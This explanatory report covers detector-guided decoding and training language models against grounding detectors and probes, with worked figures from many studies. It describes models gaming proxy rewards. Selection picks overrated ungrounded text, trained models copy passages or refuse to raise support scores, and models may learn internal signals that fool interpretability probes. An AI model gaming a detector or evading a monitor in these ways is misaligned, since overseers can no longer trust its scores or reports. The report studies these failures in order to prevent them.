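The guided-decoding results mostly start from models that made ungrounded statements very often. Newer models seem to do so less. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, maintains a leaderboard of how often models' summaries contain information that is not in the article. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of 10.4 percent in March 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 10.6 percent, according to Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026). CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) gives 12.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 in May. Both are secondary reports, and stronger models have come out since. The rates exclude articles that a model declined to summarise.

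The measured rate of ungrounded answers depends heavily on the test. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which covers slightly older models, reports rates of 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 20.7 percent for Qwen2.5 72B. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro fails on 25.8 percent of the grounding examples and the newer Gemini 3 Pro on 31.0 percent, though some of those responses may have been unhelpful rather than ungrounded. The rate on one's own documents is therefore worth measuring before trying guided decoding.

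Chunk selection cut the rate of bad summaries by 18.8 percent in relative terms. At the old rate of 51.0 percent, that prevents 96 bad summaries in every 1,000. If it achieved the same relative cut with a current model, whose rate is 10.4 percent, it would prevent about 20. With eight candidates per chunk, the extra tokens for 1,000 summaries would be enough to write 7,000 more, which is about 73 extra summaries for each bad one prevented at the old rate and about 360 at the new one.

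A smaller gain is also harder to detect. If the runs are independent, a test needs about 385 prompts per system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a cut from 50 to 40 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. It needs about 3,200 to detect a cut from 10 to 8 percent, which is also a reduction of one fifth.

The relative cut may also not stay the same, because a decoder can spoil good answers as well as fix bad ones. Suppose it fixes 25 percent of bad summaries and spoils 3 percent of good ones. Out of every 1,000 summaries, it would fix about 128 and spoil 15 if 51 percent were bad to begin with, but fix 26 and spoil 27 if 10.4 percent were.

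## How hard to select before the score misleads

If a decoder's answers still contain ungrounded text, it could sample more candidates or allow more retries. With the same model and detector, the share of grounded text can level off as attempts increase, or it can rise for a while and then fall. The outcome depends on how the decoder uses the score and which mistakes the detector makes.

### Why retries reach a plateau

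The ungrounded share of what the decoder keeps levels off when the decoder checks only whether a candidate passes. In an invented example, 30 percent of the model's candidates are ungrounded. The detector flags 56 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the grounded ones, and the decoder keeps the first candidate without a flag. Out of 1,000 candidates, 665 grounded and 132 ungrounded ones pass, so about 17 percent of what the decoder keeps is ungrounded. Every retry draws from the same mix, so the figure stays the same no matter how many retries the decoder is allowed.

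Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a is the chance that a candidate is both grounded and unflagged, and s is the chance that it is unflagged, then

P(a grounded candidate is kept within n attempts) = (a ÷ s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

Here a is 0.665 and s is 0.797, so the result is 66.5 percent with one attempt, 80.0 with two and 82.7 with three. It never exceeds 83.4 percent, because retries only make it more likely that the decoder finds something to keep.

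The formula treats every question as equally hard, but a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again. Iyengar reports that Llama 3 8B solved a typical problem from a set of mathematics questions 27 percent of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96 percent of the time. They actually did so 61 percent of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching models may not help much, since the success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80.

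Repeated errors make retries less effective than the simple example suggests. Suppose 30 percent of candidates are still ungrounded overall, but the rate is 12.5 percent on four-fifths of the questions and 100 percent on the rest. With the same detector and unlimited retries, about 25 percent of the kept text is ungrounded instead of 17 percent, because the decoder eventually accepts a candidate even on questions where every candidate is ungrounded.

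| Attempt at which a candidate first passes | Chance that it is ungrounded |
|---|---|
| First | 17% |
| Second | 42% |
| Third | 77% |

Text that passes only after many retries is therefore more likely to be ungrounded. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning, where answers that passed a checker only after many attempts were more often wrong. If an ungrounded statement does as much harm as a grounded one does good, the decoder in this example should stop after two failed attempts and withhold the text.

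Code generation gives similar results. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models retry programming problems until a solution passed a small set of tests, then checked it with a much larger set. Once they included a penalty for wrong solutions that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For weak models and high penalties, it could be zero. A grounding detector has different weaknesses from a set of program tests, but resampling doesn't make either one more accurate, so the same limit applies.

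### Why the best score can be the wrong one

Choosing the highest score carries a greater risk than accepting anything that passes. Take another invented example, in which candidates come in three kinds:

- 70 percent are grounded and score 0.6.
- 25 percent are ungrounded and score 0.3.
- 5 percent are ungrounded but score 0.9.

The decoder picks a grounded candidate if the pool has at least one grounded candidate and no ungrounded candidate that scores 0.9. For a pool of n candidates, the chance of this is 0.95ⁿ − 0.25ⁿ.

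| Candidates | Chance that the chosen one is grounded | Its average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.61 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.70 |
| 32 | 19% | 0.84 |

Selecting between two candidates mostly removes the ungrounded text that scores 0.3. A pool of 32 usually contains a candidate that scores 0.9, and selection always picks it. The average score keeps rising as the pool grows, so someone watching only the detector would think the answers were still improving.

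This detector has an AUROC of 0.83, higher than that of most detectors on short fragments. AUROC is the chance that a grounded candidate scores higher than an ungrounded one, which is the comparison a decoder makes when it has one of each. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that going from one candidate to two helps exactly when this chance is above one half. With many candidates, the result depends on which kind of text gets the very highest scores, and AUROC gives little information about that.

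Yano and colleagues also work out what happens if both kinds of score follow bell curves. If grounded text has the higher average but ungrounded text has the wider spread, selection helps at first and eventually fails. The highest grounded and ungrounded scores draw level at roughly

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in spreads)²)]

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.2 instead, n* is about 270,000. Because a small error in estimating the spread changes n* so much, the formula is better for understanding the problem than for choosing n.

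A threshold doesn't prevent this decline if the decoder then ranks the candidates that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) makes this point about safety filters, where choosing the candidate with the highest reward can amplify the filter's false acceptances. Faithfulness-oriented decoding (FOD) also combines a threshold with ranking. In the example above, its threshold of 0.85 would remove every grounded candidate.

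### Inference-time reward hacking

This decline is a case of inference-time reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a proxy reward, which the system can compute, from the true reward, which is the quality people want. A setting such as n controls how strongly the system selects. Hacking occurs if, past some threshold, stronger selection lowers the expected true reward while the proxy reward and the distance from the model's ordinary output keep rising. In the three-kind example, the proxy reward is the detector's score, the true reward is whether the text is grounded, and the threshold is three candidates, where the chance of success is very slightly higher than with two.

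Khalaf and colleagues compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest-scoring candidate is more likely than others to have an inflated score, and a larger pool makes a large overestimate more likely.

Their conditions for hacking are that quality improves with the score among the lowest-scoring candidates and worsens with it among the highest-scoring ones. If quality improves with the score at both ends, selecting harder keeps helping, and if it worsens at both ends, any selection does harm. If it worsens at the bottom and improves at the top, results first fall and then recover as selection gets harder.

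Their further claim that the curve can turn only once, whatever the pattern of true quality, is too strong. In another invented example, grounded text fills the bottom half of the score range, ungrounded text the next 30 percent, grounded text the next 19 percent and ungrounded text the top 1 percent. With n candidates, the chance of choosing grounded text is 0.5ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ. It falls from 69 percent with one candidate to 59 percent with two, rises to 82 percent with 16, and falls again to 53 percent with 64. A test with up to 16 candidates would not reveal the second fall.

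### How far selection moves the text

Detectors are trained on ordinary output, so it helps to know how far selection moves the text away from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without selection, in units called nats. If u is a candidate's percentile by score, the winner among n candidates has the probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which Khalaf and colleagues use in their analysis. The divergence is then at most

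log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

The shift is 0.2 nats for two candidates, 1.2 for eight and 2.5 for 32. A shift of 1.2 nats means, roughly, that the text the decoder keeps is 3.3 times as likely with selection as without it. The shift grows slowly, by less than 0.7 nats each time the number of candidates doubles.

Selecting chunk by chunk can shift the answer much further, because the limit applies to each choice and the shifts add up. With eight candidates for each of the 25 chunks in a 200-token answer, the total shift could reach 30 nats. Best-of-n over complete answers would need about 30 trillion samples to have the same limit. A four-chunk summary could shift by at most 4.8 nats, which is one reason results on short summaries may not carry over to long answers.

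A large divergence doesn't necessarily mean worse text, because each chunk is still only the best of eight and the shift may consist mostly of removing errors. But drawing more candidates makes it more likely that a rare detector mistake affects the answer. Suppose one chunk in 1,000 is ungrounded and gets a score so high that it always wins. Ordinary decoding draws 25 chunks per answer, so about 2.5 percent of answers include such a chunk. Guided decoding draws 200, so about 18 percent do.

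### What experiments show about grounding

The most direct evidence is in an appendix to the FOD paper. Wu and colleagues varied the number of sentences sampled in each round with Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. As the number grew, answers became more informative, while faithfulness followed a pattern they describe as "U-shaped". Read literally, this means that faithfulness fell and then recovered, whereas reward hacking would make it rise and then fall. Their recommendation to use modest numbers of samples and drafts would fit an upside-down U better, but it also takes informativeness into account.

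Even a clear fall in the grounded share in that experiment would not prove that the detector had misled the search. Drawing more samples tends to make FOD's answers longer, and later sentences are often less well supported, so the share could fall even if the detector was as accurate as before. Separating these causes would require comparing sentences at the same position in the answer.

There is even less evidence about attention-based detectors. Chuang and colleagues used eight candidates throughout, and there appears to be no published test of such a detector with more. The lookback classifier was still useful at eight, with a ten-point gain on news summaries, but they didn't test whether four would have been better or 32 worse. A related system, described in the next section, used rewards based on a model's internal features and kept improving up to 256 samples, so performance doesn't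 always decline early with internal signals.

The lookback classifier may score copied text highly even when it doesn't answer the question. If a user asks how much cargo a port handled and a candidate copies a sentence about the port's history, the heads that look back at the context may be highly active. The copied sentence would be grounded but wouldn't help the user. The classifier could also favour repetition, because some heads have negative weights and raise the score when they attend to the answer so far. Nobody seems to have tested either hypothesis by increasing n.

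The classifier's form makes such failures plausible. It adds up weighted ratios, so moving a ratio further in the favoured direction always raises the score, even when the ratio is beyond anything in the training data. Extreme combinations of ratios may be rare among eight candidates, but a larger pool contains more of them, and choosing the highest score picks them out.

Stronger selection could also favour vague text. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) offers some support for this, though with a different kind of detector. It trained a summarising model to score higher on entailment-based detectors, and the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Training changes a model's output more than selecting among its ordinary samples does, so the effect of selection may be weaker.

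More candidates also can't fix errors that the score doesn't register, such as a wrong number in a chunk's last token.

### Choosing less aggressively

The simplest remedy is to use fewer candidates. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure finds a suitable number, n, using a set of candidates that have both detector scores and trusted judgments. It estimates how quality changes with the score percentile, then finds the n at which expected quality stops rising. In the three-kind example, it would choose two or three. The judgments are expensive to collect, but one set is enough as long as the questions and the model don't change much.

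Another option is soft best-of-n, which keeps the whole pool but doesn't always choose the top candidate. It picks candidate i with probability

exp(λ · scoreᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(λ · scoreⱼ)

When λ is zero, the rule is equally likely to pick any candidate. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the three-kind example with a very large pool, the best setting, λ near 2.7, gives grounded text about 76 percent of the time. This is far better than always taking the top of 32, which gives 19 percent, but worse than taking the better of two, which gives 84 percent and uses much less computation.

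Results from other settings suggest that soft selection is useful but limited. In one of their artificial tests, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading for only the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses. With around 50 or more candidates, a tuned soft rule gave a true reward about 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied the same idea to models that control robots. With 75 candidates, moderate values of λ improved on always taking the top score, but no single value was best for both safety and task success under every kind of error. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution and adding one. This leaves one setting to tune instead of two, but too high an average still causes hacking.

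Pessimistic selection tries to identify the inflated scores themselves. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the hidden states of a reward model, which is a model that scores answers. They trained it only on typical answers, so its predictions are poor on unusual ones. Their rule subtracts a penalty for the prediction error:

adjusted score = reward − λ × (prediction error)²

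The test used answers from Llama 3.2 3B, with up to 512 candidates for each question. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Questions | Selection | Best result at any n | Result at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Reward only | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Reward with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | Reward only | 11.5 | 8.5 |
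| MATH-500 | Reward with penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| MATH-500 | Penalty only | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | Reward only | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward with penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| BigBench-Hard | Penalty only | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics, which was also the source of the small network's training data. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward. This result is evidence against the reward model as much as it is evidence for pessimism, because a decoder should not use a score that makes its selections worse.

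A version for grounding could learn the attention patterns of ordinary answers and penalise chunks with unusual ones. This would help if misleading chunks got their high scores from unusual combinations of ratios, but it would miss fluent errors with typical attention patterns and might reject an unusual but correct answer. Nobody appears to have tried it with an attention-based detector.

Other proposals involve the same trade-off between avoiding errors and using the extra candidates. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a variant that provably removes reward hacking but may be too conservative in practice. Best-of-Tails (2026), as summarised in *Whether or Where?* (2026), estimates the shape of the high end of the scores and uses it to set how cautiously to select. Yano and colleagues use the scores alone to decide when to stop sampling.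 They fit two bell curves to the scores and assume that the one with the higher average represents correct answers. This could fail badly in the three-kind example, because the highest group of scores is entirely ungrounded text.

### Checks before increasing n

Plotting quality against n is the most useful check, and a first version needs only one pool of labelled candidates. It could sample 32 candidates at each of 200 places in a set of answers and have a judge decide whether the documents support each one. Random subsets of each 32 then give estimates for two, four, eight and 16 candidates. With 200 places, a grounded share near 84 percent has a standard error of about 2.6 points, small enough to reveal a fall like the one from 84 to 66 in the example.

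This curve covers only one choice at a time. In a real answer, each chosen chunk changes the candidates that follow, so the complete decoder also has to run at several values of n. The results should include the share of text copied from the documents. If copying rises with n while useful statements decrease, that would support the hypothesis about irrelevant text.

A judge that shares the detector's training data can hide the decline. In *Helping or Herding?*, an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the scorers missed some reward hacking that a separately trained model revealed. Using several judges gives limited protection because they can all accept the same error. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. People should therefore check a sample of the chosen chunks, especially those with the highest scores.

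A widening gap between the detector's average score for the chosen chunks and the lower share that the judge accepts is also a reason to reduce n, even if the score is still rising. In the three-kind example, the score is below the accepted share with two candidates (0.61 against 84 percent), slightly above it with eight (0.70 against 66 percent) and far above it with 32 (0.84 against 19 percent). *Whether or Where?* likewise treats the accuracy of the highest scores as a warning sign, which an average over all candidates can conceal.

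A second detector can delay the decline if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it rejects 80 percent of ungrounded candidates and 10 percent of grounded ones, independently of the first detector's score, and the decoder ranks only the remaining candidates. In the three-kind example, the chance of choosing grounded text rises from 66 to 92 percent with eight candidates and from 19 to 72 percent with 32. With 128 candidates, the chance falls to 28 percent even with both detectors, so the combination still fails when the decoder chooses from enough candidates.

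The independence of detectors matters more than their number. *Helping or Herding?* used reward models to pick the best of 64 candidate summaries and measured how often the pick beat an ordinary summary. A single model's picks won 85.3 percent of the time. Picks by five models that shared the same initial training won 87.3 percent, and picks by five with separate initial training won 90 percent. For guided decoding, combining the lookback classifier with an entailment checker that reads the text is therefore likely to work better than combining it with another classifier trained on the same attention weights.

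The pool should then be the smallest one that gives most of the measured gain. The best size can differ between tasks. Iyengar found that every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in some setting, while plans based on a small labelled trial came within 0.8 points of the best choice. Until such a trial has been run on the system in question, the published results for attention-based detectors support a pool of at most eight candidates.

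## Training the generator on the detector's score

Selection adds compute to every answer. A developer can instead spend the compute once, by training the generator to write text that the detector scores highly. Reinforcement learning does this in a loop: the model samples several answers to a prompt, the detector scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely. In a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each answer's weight in the update is

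advantage = (its score − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation

For four answers that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the advantages are about +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Most versions add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, so the text doesn't drift too far.

### Two ways to raise the score

When a decoder only uses the detector's score to choose between chunks, the model's weights stay the same, and an ungrounded chunk is chosen only if the detector already overrates it. Training on the score changes the weights, which produce both the text and the internal signals. The model may learn to write better-supported text, or it may learn to write the same text with internal signals that the detector scores higher.

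In the earlier cargo example, editing the attention raised a wrong chunk's score without changing a word. Training could make the same shift permanent, so the developer couldn't switch it off and reread the chunk.

A frozen copy of the original model can read the generated text instead, and the detector can score the copy's signals. Since the copy never changes, the same text always gets the same score, and the model being trained can raise its score only by writing different text.

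Training can still favor text that the detector wrongly scores highly. With a fixed score and a divergence penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score ÷ β) and rescales. Soft best-of-n follows the same rule when the pool is very large and λ = 1 ÷ β. In the earlier example with three kinds of candidate, this rule produces grounded text 76 percent of the time when λ is 2.7, but only 41 percent when λ is 10.

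### Teaching Gemma to correct itself

The most detailed experiment with internal rewards used no retrieved documents, so it bears on grounding only by analogy. In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-3-12B to correct factual claims it had made from memory. Their detectors predicted whether a claim was true, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, not whether a context supported it. The work came from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks.

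The system uses four probes:

1. **Find the claims.** One probe reads the hidden states and marks where each factual claim begins and ends.
2. **Flag the suspect ones.** A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false and flags it at 0.7 or above.
3. **Respond.** A separate prompt tells the model that a grader has flagged the claim. The model chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short continuation that does so.
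4. **Score the response.** A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. Each estimates the chance that the response properly resolves the error.

To train the probes, Gemini checked about 5 million claims in nearly 77,000 answers and found 23 percent of them unsupported. It also graded about 660,000 of Gemma's responses to false claims. Only 15 percent of the attempted corrections fixed the error without adding a new one.

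During reinforcement learning, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of Gemma. The copy was also used to check that each response was readable and specific, so that a garbled response couldn't earn a high reward. Corrections could earn up to 0.95 and retractions at most 0.65, because admitting a mistake is easier than fixing it. Computing the rewards for the first 300 of 360 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's search fees alone would have been $344,000.

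### Where the 58 percent comes from

The trained system reduced false claims by 58 percent when it sampled 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the reward probes to help choose one. The table breaks down this reduction, with counts averaged over three runs.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Part of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, no corrections inserted | 15.8 | 10 points |
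| Corrections inserted into the running text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Successful corrections and retractions credited | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the improvement comes from inserting corrections into the text and letting the model continue from there. The model then makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, perhaps because its own corrections make it more careful. It makes slightly fewer claims overall, 59 per answer instead of 63, but the share that are false also falls, from about 25 to 16 percent.

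The last 13 points come from false claims that the system corrects but doesn't delete. It appends "actually, let me check that" and a correction, so the reader still sees the false claim first. Detector-guided decoders that delete and rewrite a chunk avoid this.

Much of the improvement doesn't require training. Based on the published counts, using the same monitor and inserted corrections with the original Gemma reduced false claims by about 31 percent. The reduction was 39 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled responses, tested in a single run, and 57 percent after reinforcement learning, with one response per flagged claim. Choosing among 32 responses added only about one more percentage point.

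Choosing among samples helped the untrained model much more. With one response, it properly fixed or retracted 17 percent of correctly flagged errors. That share rose to 31 percent with 32 responses and 34 percent with 256. It increased every time the number of samples doubled, with no sign of the decline that over-optimisation can cause. When Gemma rated the same 256 responses in words, the share was only 22 percent.

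A drawback is that the trained model almost never keeps a true claim that the monitor wrongly flags. The original model kept such claims 38 percent of the time, and the trained model kept them less than 0.1 percent of the time. The reward covered corrections and retractions but provided no comparable incentive to keep a claim. The trained system therefore altered or withdrew about 0.9 true claims per answer, while correctly resolving about 3.1 false ones. The 58 percent figure is already net of this damage. A grounding system trained in the same way might withdraw statements that the documents support whenever its detector wrongly flagged them.

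Inserted corrections also derailed about 3 percent of answers. When asked about the court case Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States, the model first corrected a false statement about a raid on a logging operation. Later it wrote that it wasn't familiar with the case, then repeatedly described the case and retracted what it had just said. Prasad and colleagues had not trained the model to continue from inserted corrections. They expect that such training and a stronger model would solve the problem.

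### Whether the probes still worked

The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* repeats a common objection that optimising against an interpretability tool eventually degrades the tool. Prasad and colleagues tested for this by having the reward probes choose among 32 responses from the trained model. The probes read either the frozen copy or the trained model itself, and in both cases the chosen response resolved the error about 55 percent of the time.

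This is reassuring, but the test couldn't have revealed much. A single response from the trained model succeeded 52 percent of the time, so even random selection would have trailed by only about three points. A more sensitive test would measure the probes' AUROC in separating the trained model's good responses from its bad ones.

The monitor that flags claims had an AUROC of 0.94 in offline tests. In the live system, with corrections inserted, 85 percent of its flags were right (its precision) and it caught 56 percent of the false claims (its recall). Precision and recall were measured at one threshold, so they aren't directly comparable with an AUROC. The live task was also harder, because the monitor had to find the claims itself and read the trained model's hidden states.

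Without inserted corrections, the monitor's recall, calculated from the published counts, was 62 percent on the original model and 61 percent on the trained one. With inserted corrections, recall fell from 62 to 56 percent. The monitor may have become slightly worse on the trained model's text, or the remaining errors may have been harder to detect. The training never rewarded the model for avoiding this monitor, so these figures don't show how such a reward would affect the monitor.

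Other checks showed little sign that the model had learned to avoid errors by saying less. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6. Gemini preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9 percent of 999 pairs. These checks are weaker because Gemini also supplied the training labels, though people reviewed more than 500 of its verdicts.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case the model found it easier to learn the behaviour than to evade the probes. They credit the frozen copy and the readability checks, but accept that more optimisation could change this. They report no run in which the rewards came from the trained model's own hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference the frozen copy made.

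The quality of the score matters too. An earlier version of the project used Gemma's verbal ratings as the reward, and the model made more false claims after training than before.

### Training method and retraining the detector

The way the score is used in training may affect whether the detector still works afterward. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two methods on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training.

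In the first method, preference training, the model wrote five responses to each toxic comment. A probe scored the responses for toxicity, and training made the least toxic one more likely relative to the most toxic. The model learned only from the texts, because the update didn't pass through the probe. In the second method, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while the training loss included the probe's toxicity score. Each update could move the hidden states directly towards values that the probe scored as harmless.

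The table gives the AUROC after training for the probe used in training, probes held out from training, and new probes trained on the finished model.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probe used | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from a probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Fine-tuning without a probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
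| Fine-tuning with a probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

Preference training cut toxic responses from 23 percent and left the probe fully usable. With fine-tuning, the penalty lowered the existing probe's AUROC from 0.974 to 0.942, which Wehner and Fritz interpret as partial evasion. That probe was still accurate, and a new one recovered the lost AUROC. The penalty itself achieved little, since the difference between 35 and 38 percent is three responses in a test of 100. All the results come from one run per method, so the contrast between preference training and fine-tuning is suggestive at most.

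Wehner and Fritz think fine-tuning lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless text but mostly preserved their order. If so, the change would hardly affect a decoder that ranks candidates, but one that deletes text below a fixed score would need a new threshold.

In other work, probes stopped working on the trained models. One possible remedy is to retrain the detector as the model changes, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on honesty. After each update to Qwen3-14B, the method updated the probes using the model's current hidden states for the same labelled examples. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, with little loss of general ability. New probes trained on two of the finished models had AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original model.

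When the same method was used to target harmlessness, many responses turned into disrupted text. A probe score doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, so training needs a separate check on quality.

The developer could retrain a grounding detector cheaply by reusing the labelled summaries, running them through the updated model to recompute the lookback ratios and then refitting the classifier. But the old summaries wouldn't contain any new kinds of error the model had learned to make, so the developer would still need to label some new summaries.

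### Training with retrieved documents

Several 2026 studies train models with a reward for text that the supplied context supports, and most use a separate checker to measure that support. One reason is that rewarding only correct answers can make grounding worse. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding only correct answers improved a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's task score but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses backtracking during training. A checker tests the model's reasoning sentence by sentence, and the system cuts the text at the first unsupported sentence and samples again from there.

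Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, used an internal signal, the model's own probabilities. Their reward compares how likely the model finds its answer with all the documents and with one supporting document removed:

reward = [log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | one removed)] ÷ √T

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and the removed document is the one that most affects the answer's probability. The reward is zero if the difference is too small. This reward resembles SynCheck's measure of the context's influence but requires training data that identifies the supporting documents.

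Without the length term, the model learned to write repetitive answers that ran to the maximum length, because every extra token could add to the total. Dividing by T slowed learning too much, and dividing by its square root was a workable compromise.

With reasoning turned on, training with the detector's score raised Qwen3-8B from 84.7 to 88.1 percent on a test that separates reading the documents from remembering facts, while a reward based only on correct answers raised it to 86.7. Across two models, with and without reasoning, the advantage over the correctness-only reward ranged from zero to 3.6 points.

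The model being trained computes both probabilities, so it can raise the reward without changing its answer, by making the answer less likely when the document is missing. Tan and colleagues found that the answers became steadily less likely without the document, which they take as a sign that the model had stopped relying on memory. Its accuracy without any documents stayed about the same, so it hadn't simply forgotten facts. But they didn't count ungrounded statements, so we can't tell how much of the higher reward came from better-supported text.

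Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, give the clearest evidence of a score rising while answers get worse. They rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for the share of its sentences that a text checker found supported by the retrieved passages. On one set of questions, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Before | After | After, with divergence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences (the reward) | 87.1% | 98.9% | 92.3% |
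| Text copied from the passages | 38.8% | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 | 60 |
| Refusals | 6.1% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Score for containing the correct answers | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 |

The model copied because copied sentences are almost always supported. If ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

R = s_own + ρ × (s_copied − s_own)

where s_own and s_copied are the shares of original and copied sentences that the checker accepts. Suppose these are 89 and 97 percent. Copying 70 percent of sentences instead of 40 percent raises the reward from 92.2 to 94.6 percent, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. Penalising divergence stopped the extra copying but led to more refusals and emptier sentences. Penalising copying directly made the model refuse 64.5 percent of the questions.

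The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose gives credit to each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of its words come from passages copied word for word, in runs of five or more.
- The checker would not accept it on the basis of the question alone, which rules out empty statements.
- The retrieved passages support it.

Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence gains nothing from being in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, the median reduction in errors among sentences the models wrote themselves was 38 percent, and the median increase in supported ones was 46 percent. Human reviewers found 33.2 percent of sentences in Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsupported before training and 24.8 percent after.

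The trained models also refused less often, even when the passages didn't contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the original model's refusal. A system that must recognise when the documents don't settle a question would need a separate reward for refusing.

An agent that chooses its own searches can also game a grounding reward by changing how much it retrieves. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical system, warns that the agent could retrieve too little, leaving nothing to be faithful to, or so much that almost anything it says has support. It therefore gives the reward for a correct answer only if the answer is also faithful, and penalises both skipping retrieval and searching too often.

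Nobody appears to have trained a generator with retrieved documents on the score of the lookback classifier or of a hidden-state probe for grounding. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) comes close. It uses a probe to mark retrieved statements that conflict with the model's memory, then trains the model with a loss that increases attention to those statements, but the probe's score is not the training target. This kind of training changes the attention patterns that the lookback classifier uses as input, so the classifier would need refitting afterwards.

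A generator trained on the lookback score would probably learn to raise it by copying from the retrieved documents. Computing the score with a frozen copy of the model wouldn't prevent this, since copied text may score highly there too. The copying test from Pham and colleagues only compares strings of words, so it could be applied before any detector, including one that uses attention.
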